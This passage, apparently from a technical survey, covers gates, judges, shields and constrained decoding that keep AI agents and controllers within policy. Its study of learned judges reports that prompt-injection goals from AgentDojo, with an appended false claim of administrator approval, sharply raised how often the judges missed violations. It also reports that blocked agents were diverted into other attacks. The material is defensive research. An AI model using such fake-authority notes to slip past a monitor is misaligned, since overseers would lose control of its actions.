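Like the requirement that every payment get a receipt, the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, so no gate can enforce it. If the gate refuses the first payment, it blocks an action from the compliant run "pay, confirm". If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the assistant has broken the policy and the gate can't undo the payment.

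A monitor could enforce the policy if it could hold the payment in a queue until the confirmation came. But the confirmation is usually a receipt from the recipient, who won't send it until the money arrives.

Designers can settle for a related policy that is a safety property. In Schneider's version, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except serve that customer. The seller can't take the money and move on to other business, but can still stop work altogether, so service isn't guaranteed. The assistant could similarly refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which leaves at most one payment at risk. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for unfinished obligations. Its gate stops an agent from discarding them, but the agent may never find a way to complete them.

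An escrow lets a system withhold a payment. In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a travel agency's agent must book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa for a family. The system holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the agent proves it has done both. If the authorities refuse the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. The escrow prevents the agency from collecting the fee without arranging the trip, though it can't guarantee that the family gets its trip.

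It is also possible to check a whole plan before the agent acts on any of it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, have a language model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Their software converts the program into a finite diagram of possible steps and checks rules such as

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

along every path. This works because the plan contains the future actions that a gate lacks. If some path leaves a ticket open, the software describes that path to the model, which tries to repair the plan. The drawback is that the model must settle every branch of the plan before any tool has returned a result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* adds that for tasks of realistic size, the number of states that such checks have to explore grows explosively.

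### The price of a richer rule language

A gate can enforce any safety property whose good prefixes its memory can recognise, so a more powerful memory lets it enforce more properties. But if the memory is as powerful as possible, people can no longer analyse the rules in advance. One basic check is whether a rule set ever forbids anything. A rule that can never apply is probably a mistake, and whoever wrote it would want to know before relying on it.

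Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers whose only memory is two such counters. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter, and another subtracts 1 or, if the counter is at zero, jumps to a different instruction. No program can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. Any Minsky machine can be turned into a policy that carries out one of its instructions each time the assistant performs an action called "tick", and that forbids the tick on which the machine would halt. This policy forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could answer the question for every policy could also solve the halting problem for these machines.

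A gate could still enforce this policy easily by running the machine one instruction at a time. But no method can determine beforehand, for every such policy, whether the gate will ever refuse anything.

Ray also defines a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer. Counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and one recipient's counter can't affect the rule for another recipient. Two simplifications make the analysis finite. First, with a cap of $1,000, all totals above $1,000 are equivalent because a total never comes back down. The analysis can treat them all as $1,001, which leaves 1,002 possible values (0 to 1,001) instead of infinitely many. Second, the analysis needs to follow only one recipient, because all the counters obey the same rule independently, so if any recipient could exceed the cap, this one could. The problem is then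 decidable in polynomial space, so the memory required grows moderately with the size of the rule set, although the running time may grow exponentially.

Many everyday policies fit into this language:

- Users must log in before they open a record, and one user's login doesn't count for another.
- Spending on each recipient has a cap.
- An agent may perform an action only so many times an hour.
- After the user revokes access, the agent sends nothing.
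- Each resource on a fixed list has an overall quota.

The email assistant's transfer cap qualifies because the gate starts a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one. Cedar, the AWS rule language, is analysable because it has no memory, but Ray's result shows that a rule language can have some memory and still be analysable.

Simple rules can fall outside the restricted language. If refunds replenish a budget, the rule needs a counter that can go down. "Never refund a customer more than they have paid" compares two running totals. Rules that compare counters can cause the same difficulty even if every counter only rises, because the difference between two rising totals can go up or down. A particular rule like this may still be easy to analyse, but Ray's method no longer guarantees an answer.

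If a rule is too complex for a gate to decide immediately, the agent can supply a proof that its action complies. Ciliberto and colleagues require every tool call to come with a proof that it satisfies the contract. Their gate only checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one, so the contract can contain any precise statement about what must hold. But an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action would have complied.

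### What the theorem assumes

Like any guarantee from a gate, Ray's theorem applies only if the model can't bypass or tamper with the gate. The rules must also cover every way of performing an action. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages after reading a file fails if the definition of "send" leaves out some obscure way the program can send them.

The theorem also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the outside world. This is reasonable for most blocked emails, but less so for a blocked insurance payment if missing it ends the cover. A refusal can also change the model's behaviour, since the model may retry or look for another route. The gate remains sound because soundness covers every sequence of proposals, including those that respond to refusals. Completeness covers only runs that comply throughout, so the theorem doesn't measure how much useful work the assistant does after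 a refusal.

The strongest assumption is that the gate receives the correct value for every predicate. Whether an email contains personal data, for example, is decided by a fallible judge. If the judge is wrong, the gate can apply its rules correctly and still allow an email that discloses a patient's diagnosis to a stranger.

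## Turning text and images into facts that rules can read

Rules that use only amounts, addresses and dates leave out much of what people care about. Predicates about meaning, such as "this email contains personal data" or "there is a pedestrian on the road", make the rules more general, but a learned model has to decide whether they are true. The guarantee then depends on the model's answers, and it becomes less reliable the more often the model is wrong.

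### Two kinds of error

In Ray's definition, a judge that flags every action whose score *s* reaches a threshold θ has two error rates:

false-block rate α = P(s ≥ θ, given that the action complies)

missed-violation rate β = P(s < θ, given that the action breaks the policy)

The false-block rate is a share of harmless emails, while the missed-violation rate is a share of violations, and this difference matters when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 emails break the policy, and the judge has a false-block rate of 1% and a missed-violation rate of 10%. The gate stops 90 of the 100 violations but also 999 harmless emails, so about eleven of every twelve blocked emails are harmless.

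Suppose now that a judge gives only three scores, distributed like this:

| Score | Share of harmless emails | Share of violating emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 60% |

A gate that blocks only high scores has a false-block rate of 5% and a missed-violation rate of 40%. If it also blocks medium scores, the rates become 20% and 10%. Blocking only some medium scores, chosen at random, gives rates in between. For example, if the gate blocks each medium score with 50% probability, the rates are 12.5% and 25%.

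No other way of using these scores does better. A high score is 12 times as common among violations as among harmless emails, a medium score is twice as common, and a low score is an eighth as common. The best rule blocks emails in that order, starting with high scores, until it catches enough violations. Neyman and Pearson proved this in 1933 for statistical tests in general, and Ray applies it to gates. For any fixed information, a curve gives the lowest possible false-block rate at each missed-violation rate. A different threshold, an ensemble of judges or a wrapper that reprocesses the scores can't go below this curve if it uses only that information.

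An ensemble can still help, because several judges together may use an email's text better than a single judge does. In one of Ray's comparisons, averaging three judges gave slightly better results than the best of them alone, though the difference may be due to chance. But an ensemble can't do better than the best possible use of the text.

Getting below the curve takes new information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical and followed the same instruction, but one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of a tool, which had no authority to give orders. A judge that examined only the call could do no better than chance. Given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in almost every pair, scoring 96.7% with ties counted as half. Two smaller models mostly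 failed to use this information. One with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored exactly 50%.

### A test of 23 judges

Ray's main test used 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Ninety-seven were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Twenty-three judges, including open models, commercial ones and models built as safety filters, rated the same instructions for risk.

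The usual measure of a judge's accuracy is the probability that it scores a random violation above a random harmless item. The 23 judges ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. Ray compared the other judges with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that scored 81%, and found none clearly better. However, with so few items, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

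Ray then tried to set thresholds that would keep the missed-violation rate below a target. The method sorts the scores of *n* known violations and puts the threshold at the *k*th lowest, where *k* is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. If future violations resemble the known ones, the missed-violation rate stays within the target on average. With a 5% target, *k* is at least 1 only if *n* is at least 19. Ray set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The first half had only 17 or 18 violations, so *k* was zero and the gate had to block everything, whichever judge it used. With a 10% target, the gate using Gemma missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

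These figures probably overstate how often judges would err in a real product. The items were instructions without the conversation history, and some of the attackers' goals would have been harmless if a user had requested them. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations at the same target and wrongly blocked only 3% of harmless calls. A judge's error rates therefore have to be measured on the policy and traffic it will face.

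They also have to allow for attackers, whose messages won't resemble the known violations. Ray appended a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, this raised the missed-violation rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this part of the study. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three, which included two Claude models, were inconclusive. The same note would not affect the daily transfer cap, because the gate adds up payments without using a judge.

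### When a block changes the next proposal

The best curve applies to a single decision, or to a series in which blocking a proposal doesn't affect what the model proposes next. Agents often react to a refusal, and then the curve no longer determines what must be given up to reach a given level of safety.

Ray's proof compares two systems, which could be two email assistants. Suppose each proposes a first email that breaks the policy half the time. If the gate allows that email, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the first assistant's next email is still harmless, but the second assistant tries again, and half of its new emails break the policy. If the judge gives every email the same score, the gate can prevent all violations only by blocking the first email from either assistant and the second assistant's next email too. On average, it then blocks half a harmless email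 per task from the first assistant and one from the second. The two assistants behave identically without a gate, so nobody could learn of this difference from logs of their ungated behaviour, however long.

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material it read. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate cut successful attacks to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls and task completion fell to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 could be due to chance.

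In a rerun of 389 of these tasks, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can divert an agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs, though, because even with no gate, the number of successful attacks on those tasks changed from 45 to 38.

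### How errors add up over a long task

A false-block rate that looks small for one action can be a nuisance over a whole task. If a task consists of *H* harmless actions and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − α)^H

With a false-block rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false block in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Over 200 actions, it is 87%. To keep it below 5% over 50 actions, the judge would need a false-block rate of about 0.1%.

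Missed violations accumulate in the same way, but only actions that break the policy can add to them. If each action has probability *q* of being a violation, Ray's formula for the probability of at least one missed violation over H actions is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. When 2% of actions are violations and the judge misses 10% of them, this probability is about 9.5% over 50 actions.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that wrongly flags one invoice from a certain supplier will probably flag the next one too. The average is still half a false block per 50 actions, but the false blocks are concentrated in fewer tasks, which may be impossible to finish.

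Dividing the permitted risk among the actions limits the risk over a whole task without assuming independence. A 5% limit on missed violations over 50 actions allows 0.1% for each action. At that level, Ray's method for setting thresholds requires at least 999 known violations; with fewer, the gate must block everything. Setting the threshold on recordings of whole tasks avoids the division by 50, but the recorded tasks must then resemble future ones.

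### Learning to read from the answers

The judges so far were separate models attached to a gate. Many neuro-symbolic systems instead learn their predicates through the rules themselves, so people don't have to label every fact. DeepProbLog (2018), a standard example, can learn to add handwritten digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes how a neural network turns each image into a digit and a logic program then works out the sum.

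During training, the system receives pairs of images with their sum, but nobody labels the individual digits. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 2, and the label is 5. The network might give the first image an 80% probability of being a 3 and 20% of being an 8, and the second a 90% probability of being a 2 and 10% of being a 7. The logic program combines these:

P(sum = 5) = P(3, 2) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

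P(sum = 10) = P(3, 7) + P(8, 2) = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

P(sum = 15) = P(8, 7) = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct sum, here by raising the probabilities it assigns to the 3 and the 2. The addition rule lets the network learn about each image from a label for the pair. Renkhoff and colleagues class DeepProbLog among the designs whose parts all learn together.

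### Reasoning shortcuts

A correct sum doesn't prove that the network has read the digits correctly. Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of pair: a 2 with a 3, labelled 5, and a 2 with a 4, labelled 6. If r(2) is the digit the network assigns to images of a 2, and so on, the data require only that

r(2) + r(3) = 5 and r(2) + r(4) = 6

Six assignments satisfy both equations, one for each value of r(2) from 0 to 5. In one of them, the network reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. It gets all the training sums right, but when given a 3 and a 4, it answers 5 instead of 7.

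Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives the right answers and obeys the rules, but its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed the problem systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and concluded that it casts doubt on how far people can trust existing neuro-symbolic systems.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. A car learns to obey the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" from examples of when to stop. Both conditions lead to the same action, so the network may learn to report a red light whenever it detects either one. The car still stops correctly, but it wrongly reports a red light when there are only pedestrians. Its owner then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if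 there are no pedestrians. Because the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car drives at them in an emergency. A proof that the car obeys both rules would not prevent this, because the proof would cover only the predicate called "pedestrian", which this network doesn't apply to the people on the road.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler shortcut, in which a model satisfies any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always answering that P is false. If the email assistant's judge learned mainly from penalties for breaking the rule "if a message contains personal data, its recipient is on the approved list", it could avoid every penalty by never finding any personal data.

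Accuracy on the training task can't reveal either kind of shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights, and investigates when a set of rules permits only the intended reading. The remedies work by ruling out the other readings:

- **Label some of the facts directly.** In the digit example, a few images labelled as a 2 would be enough, because the sums then determine the 3 and the 4.
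- **Widen the training data.** A pair of 2s labelled 4 would have the same effect, since r(2) + r(2) = 4 has only one solution.
- **Train on several tasks at once.** If the car learned the ordinary rule and the emergency rule together, confusing pedestrians with red lights would produce wrong answers during training.
- **Tie each concept to typical examples.** *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) does this with prototypes, which the network compares with new inputs.

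Some plausible remedies for wrongly learned concepts fail. DeepProbLog learned the wrong concepts on a task that asks whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. Wrong concepts can still give the right answer on this task. For example, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 in two of the bits never changes the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* reports that the concepts were still wrong after the researchers also trained the system to reconstruct its input from them. Labelling the concepts directly is the most straightforward remedy, but it requires the human effort that this kind of training was supposed to save. Marconato and colleagues regard finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling as an open problem.

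A judge trained on messages that people have labeled by whether they contain personal data is less prone to this problem, because it learns the predicate directly. It still misclassifies some messages, as any classifier does.

### Putting a neural network in the specification

Learned predicates can also help with proofs about a model. Nobody has a formula for "contains a stop sign", any more than for "contains personal data". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose to put a second network in the specification where the formula is missing. If *f* is the network that drives a car and *g* is a network trained to detect stop signs, the specification becomes

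for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can treat the two networks as one larger network and search for an image that makes *g* output "yes" and *f* output anything except "decelerate".

Xie and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One specification required the classifier to give the right label whenever a separate detector recognised that digit or sign. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, which took images of 16 by 16 pixels and had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. It found counterexamples for the digit networks, except in one case where it ran out of time.

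Such a proof establishes that two networks agree in a particular way on every possible input, but not that the car brakes for stop signs. If neither network recognises a sign half covered in snow, the car drives on and the specification still holds. It would also hold if *g* never detected anything. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to miss the same signs. They also suggest regulators could publish reference detectors, which would at least let outsiders test one detector thoroughly and use it for many products.

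A learned predicate can also make failed proofs more useful. When the verifier searched for any input on which a digit classifier had low confidence, it mostly found random noise. Xie and colleagues then added a network that measures how closely an image resembles the training data, and restricted the search to images that scored high enough. The counterexamples now looked like digits, which gives a developer realistic failures to fix.

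### How well current models read

Even for text, checks that depend on reading are much less reliable than checks of stored values. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* tested a system that helps an expert write reports on damaged medical devices, with 100 runs for each type of check. A logical check for required information in the input caught every omission. Pattern matching caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers in the finished reports. Comparing the meanings of whole sentences with a language-processing model caught 72% of invented statements and 65% of missing ones. A plausible invention can be worded much like a true statement, and an omitted detail leaves no text to compare. The results cover only one profession, and a stronger model might do better than this fairly simple method of comparing sentences.

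The best general-purpose models are currently weaker at reading images than text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A gate needs that consistency because it makes the same kind of decision many times.

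Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on one test by Kelly and colleagues. This doesn't mean that models misread 73% of images, because the figure depends on how many of the questions were visual and how they were selected. A starting question was kept only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text, so letting a judge reason for longer may not correct what it misperceived.

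Two other tests from 2026 had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models have consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 problems that require a careful search of an image, such as counting faces or separate regions. The best of six models tested in July, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of them (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced those six and may do better. A designer writing a rule that limits the number of people on a railway platform might still prefer to take the count from the turnstiles, which doesn't require a model to interpret an image.

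## Blocking unsafe next steps in controllers and text generators

Even a checker with accurate facts can act too late. The email assistant's gate can check an email just before sending, because an unsent email usually does no harm. But a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, when it hasn't yet broken any rule about staying on the road. Its checker must therefore determine which next steps leave a safe way to continue, and block the others.

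The same mechanism can keep a language model's output in a fixed format. Here the possible next steps are pieces of text, and the checker removes any piece that would make a valid answer impossible.

### Computing the safe actions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to build a shield that keeps such a system safe both during training and afterwards:

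1. Write an abstract model of the environment. For each state and action, it gives every state that might come next, and it leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety.
2. Write a safety specification, which marks some states as violations.
3. Find the set W of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state of W, allow exactly those actions whose every possible outcome is also in W.

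The third step works by elimination. It starts with W₀, all the states that aren't violations, and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : for some action a, every possible next state is in Wₖ}

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are W.

Take a robot that moves one square at a time on this grid and must never enter the hole:

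```
A    B    C    D
E    F*   G*   hole
```

The starred squares are icy. Whatever the robot tries to do there, it may slide one square east instead. A move into a wall leaves it where it is.

The first pass removes G, because every action there might end in the hole. The second removes F, because every action there might end in G. The third removes nothing, so W consists of A, B, C, D and E. The shield blocks the move south from B, C and D and the move east from E, and allows everything else. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the robot move from E to F and then to G, where no action is safe.

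Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The shield is sound if the model covers everything that the real environment can do. It is also as permissive as the model allows, because it blocks only actions that could make a violation unavoidable in some environment that fits the model. Some of those actions may be safe in the real environment. For example, the shield would keep the robot off F even if the ice never made it slip.

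Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and an Atari game. The shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. These were small problems, and the shields for the grids, car and tank each took at most about two seconds to compute.

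### Allowing a small risk

If the robot slips only 1% of the time, F is nearly safe. A robot that heads north from F falls only if it slips there and again on G, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The basic shield ignores probabilities, so it treats F like the hole.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield that compares risks. For each action, it computes the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. It allows the action if

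δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. A higher δ makes the shield stricter.

They tried this on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so they left them out of the model, which cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also limited the calculation to the next ten steps. These are the averages over 300 training games:

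| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The learner used only three facts about the game, so a stronger learner might gain less from a shield.

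Comparing risks one step at a time doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because small risks can add up. The method can also be too strict. In the grid, standing still on E carries no risk, so any δ above zero forbids the move to F.

A designer would often prefer to set a limit directly, such as "at most 1% of runs may end in the hole". *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some agents that comply. In an example much like the one used in the proof, a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure. The robot is allowed to fail in at most half of all runs.

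A robot that takes the bad door in only one of the two rooms complies, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with a compliant robot must therefore leave both bad doors open, so it can't stop a robot that takes the bad door in both rooms and fails every time. As with the clinic's message, compliance depends on more than the run that the shield observes.

A shield can still be safe if it fixes in advance where the agent may take the permitted risk, for example by letting it open the bad door only in the first room. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what an agent tries to do. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on crashes, the classical shield allowed 21% of a reward-seeking agent's actions, while Heck's shield allowed up to 66%. With a 1% limit, theirs allowed only 22%. A variant of Jansen's shield allowed every action under the 20% limit, and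 the drone crashed 24% of the time.

### Environments without a reliable model

All of these shields need a model of the environment. When the environment is a program, software can sometimes generate the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does this with a single command for small grid worlds, such as one with a slippery cliff beside lava.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the model from samples and allow for the error in the estimates. For each possible transition, they compute a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and the shield then assumes the worst case within every range. If a robot has tried an icy square N times without slipping, the upper end of a 95% range for the chance of a slip is

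1 − 0.025^(1/N)

This is 31% after 10 trials, 3.6% after 100 and 0.04% after 10,000. If the robot has tried F and G 10 times each without slipping, the worst-case chance of falling from F is about 10%. With 100 such trials of each, it is about 0.13%. The actual ranges are wider because the method requires all of them to be right at once.

The researchers tested this on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few samples, the shielded systems earned little reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the method couldn't produce a shield. With many samples, the reward came close to that of a shield built from the true probabilities. In the tests, the safety limit held whenever the method produced a shield. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward, but frequently broke the safety limit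 when there were few samples.

The method needs a simulator or earlier data that covers every action in every safety-relevant state. It also needs a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities, because no number of samples can rule out an event that hasn't happened yet. These conditions are realistic for a warehouse robot on a mapped floor, but much less so for an assistant with internet access. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that existing ways of verifying a system as it learns, including shields, rest on assumptions that fail in open-ended settings, where people most need guarantees.

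### Handing control to a backup

Engineers can avoid computing safe actions for every state if they have a backup controller that can return the system to safety. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a long-standing design in which a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe one. The monitor lets the untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, run only while the safe controller could still recover the system.

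Engineers then don't need to prove anything about the neural network. They only need to show that the safe controller can recover from every state in some region, and that the monitor always switches before the system leaves that region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the neural network. A delivery robot's backup might only be able to return the robot to its planned path.

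The size of the proved region limits performance. Suppose a car travels at speed v and its backup controller brakes at a constant rate b. It needs a distance of

v² / (2b)

to stop. At 20 metres per second with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the engineers can prove only 2.5 m/s², because the road might be wet, the monitor must take over 80 metres before an obstacle, even on a dry day. The car stays safe but brakes much earlier than it needs to.

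*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by proving many recovery regions in advance, each for a narrow range of conditions. While the robot drives, the monitor assembles the region that fits the current situation and can choose among several backup controllers. In tests that included a physical robot, the design kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time available.

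It can be hard to prove that even a simple backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement, so both controllers can be unverified. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan that starts with that command and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car.
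3. The monitor checks the whole plan against a model of the system.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it discards the plan and carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. The proof holds whatever mistakes the two controllers make, but it depends on the monitor's check, the model of the system and there being a safe plan at the start.

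Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. The backup used neural networks based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, a common test case for neural-network verifiers. Proofs about such a network's individual outputs don't establish that aircraft following its advice will avoid each other. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, under the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. The black-box design, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept the closest pair 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the minimum distance was 1,500.5 feet.

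The black-box design can also interfere less than the original. With four aircraft, the original system was safe but sent them on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The black-box version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they stayed closer to their direct routes. A poor backup makes the monitor reject more of the main controller's commands, but the system remains safe. If the monitor doesn't finish its check in time, the system follows the stored plan. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or movements, a check took about 2 milliseconds.

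### Masking tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. To enforce a format, a designer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each choice, a program finds the tokens that can't lead to a valid text, sets their probabilities to zero, and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. This is called constrained decoding, and the set of removed tokens is called the mask.

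Suppose a payment tool accepts only text of the form `{"amount": 200}`, with a whole number in place of 200. After the colon and space, the mask leaves only tokens that start with a digit. Once the model has written a digit, it may write more digits or the closing bracket. A single token may span several parts of the grammar, such as the last digit and the bracket, so the program has to test each token as a whole.

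In the terms used for shields, the permitted set W contains every partial text that has some valid ending. W is easier to find for a text generator than for a robot, because nothing external, such as ice or an opponent, changes the text between tokens. The guarantee can still fail if the model reaches its length limit before finishing, unless the mask accounts for the remaining length.

The guarantee covers only the form of the text. A correctly formatted transfer can contain the wrong amount, and a mask can make a model more likely to give the wrong answer. Suppose a model must reply "Approve" or "Refuse" to a refund request that it would normally refuse. It starts with the token "Appro" 60% of the time, mostly to write "Approval would break the policy", and continues with "ve" in only 5% of those cases. It starts with "Refuse" the other 40% of the time, and stops there in 90% of those cases.

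Without a mask, 3% of the model's replies are "Approve" and 36% are "Refuse", so about 92% of the valid replies are refusals. The mask allows "Appro" as the start of "Approve", then allows only "ve" next, so replies that would have continued differently also become "Approve". With the mask, the model approves 60% of the time. Discarding invalid replies and asking again would preserve the original proportions but take longer.

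### Strict formats and reasoning

Language models often solve problems more accurately when they write out intermediate steps, and a strict output format can leave no room for them. Tam and colleagues, in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), found that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, a strict format sometimes helped.

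Part of the effect came from how the formats were designed. In one test, a model filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, also objected that the free and structured conditions had used different prompts. When it repeated three of the reasoning tasks with more closely matched prompts, the structured answers were slightly more accurate than the free ones. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but its objection about the prompts is sound.

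*CRANE* (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, explains that a grammar permitting only final answers makes the model do all of its work within a few tokens, which is too little computation for some problems. CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely and turns the mask on only when the model writes a marker that opens a formal expression. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both fully constrained and unconstrained generation on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic.

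Geng and colleagues, in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), found that constrained decoding with a field for reasoning improved accuracy by up to 4% on tasks that included school mathematics. These studies used models that are now old, so the size of the effects may have changed. Together they suggest that the harm comes mainly from formats that leave no room to reason, which a designer can avoid. But the mask does not check the free reasoning, so its guarantee applies only to the final answer.

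### Penalties and built-in properties

Developers can also use rules during training, by penalising a model for outputs that break them. One common penalty, called semantic loss, is

penalty = −log P(the output satisfies the rule)

Suppose a network gives separate probabilities for "approve" and "refuse", and the rule is that exactly one must be true. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the penalty is 0.48. If training moves these outputs to 0.95 and 0.02, the probability of satisfying the rule rises to about 0.93 and the penalty falls to 0.07. Violations are now less likely on this input, but still possible, and the network may do worse on inputs unlike those in its training data.

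Alshiekh and colleagues found that, in one of their grid worlds, a learner with large penalties for unsafe actions and no shield earned less reward than a shielded one. They also warn that a learner trained with both penalties and a shield may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. But penalties can help alongside a mask or shield, because a model that already tends to comply needs fewer corrections.

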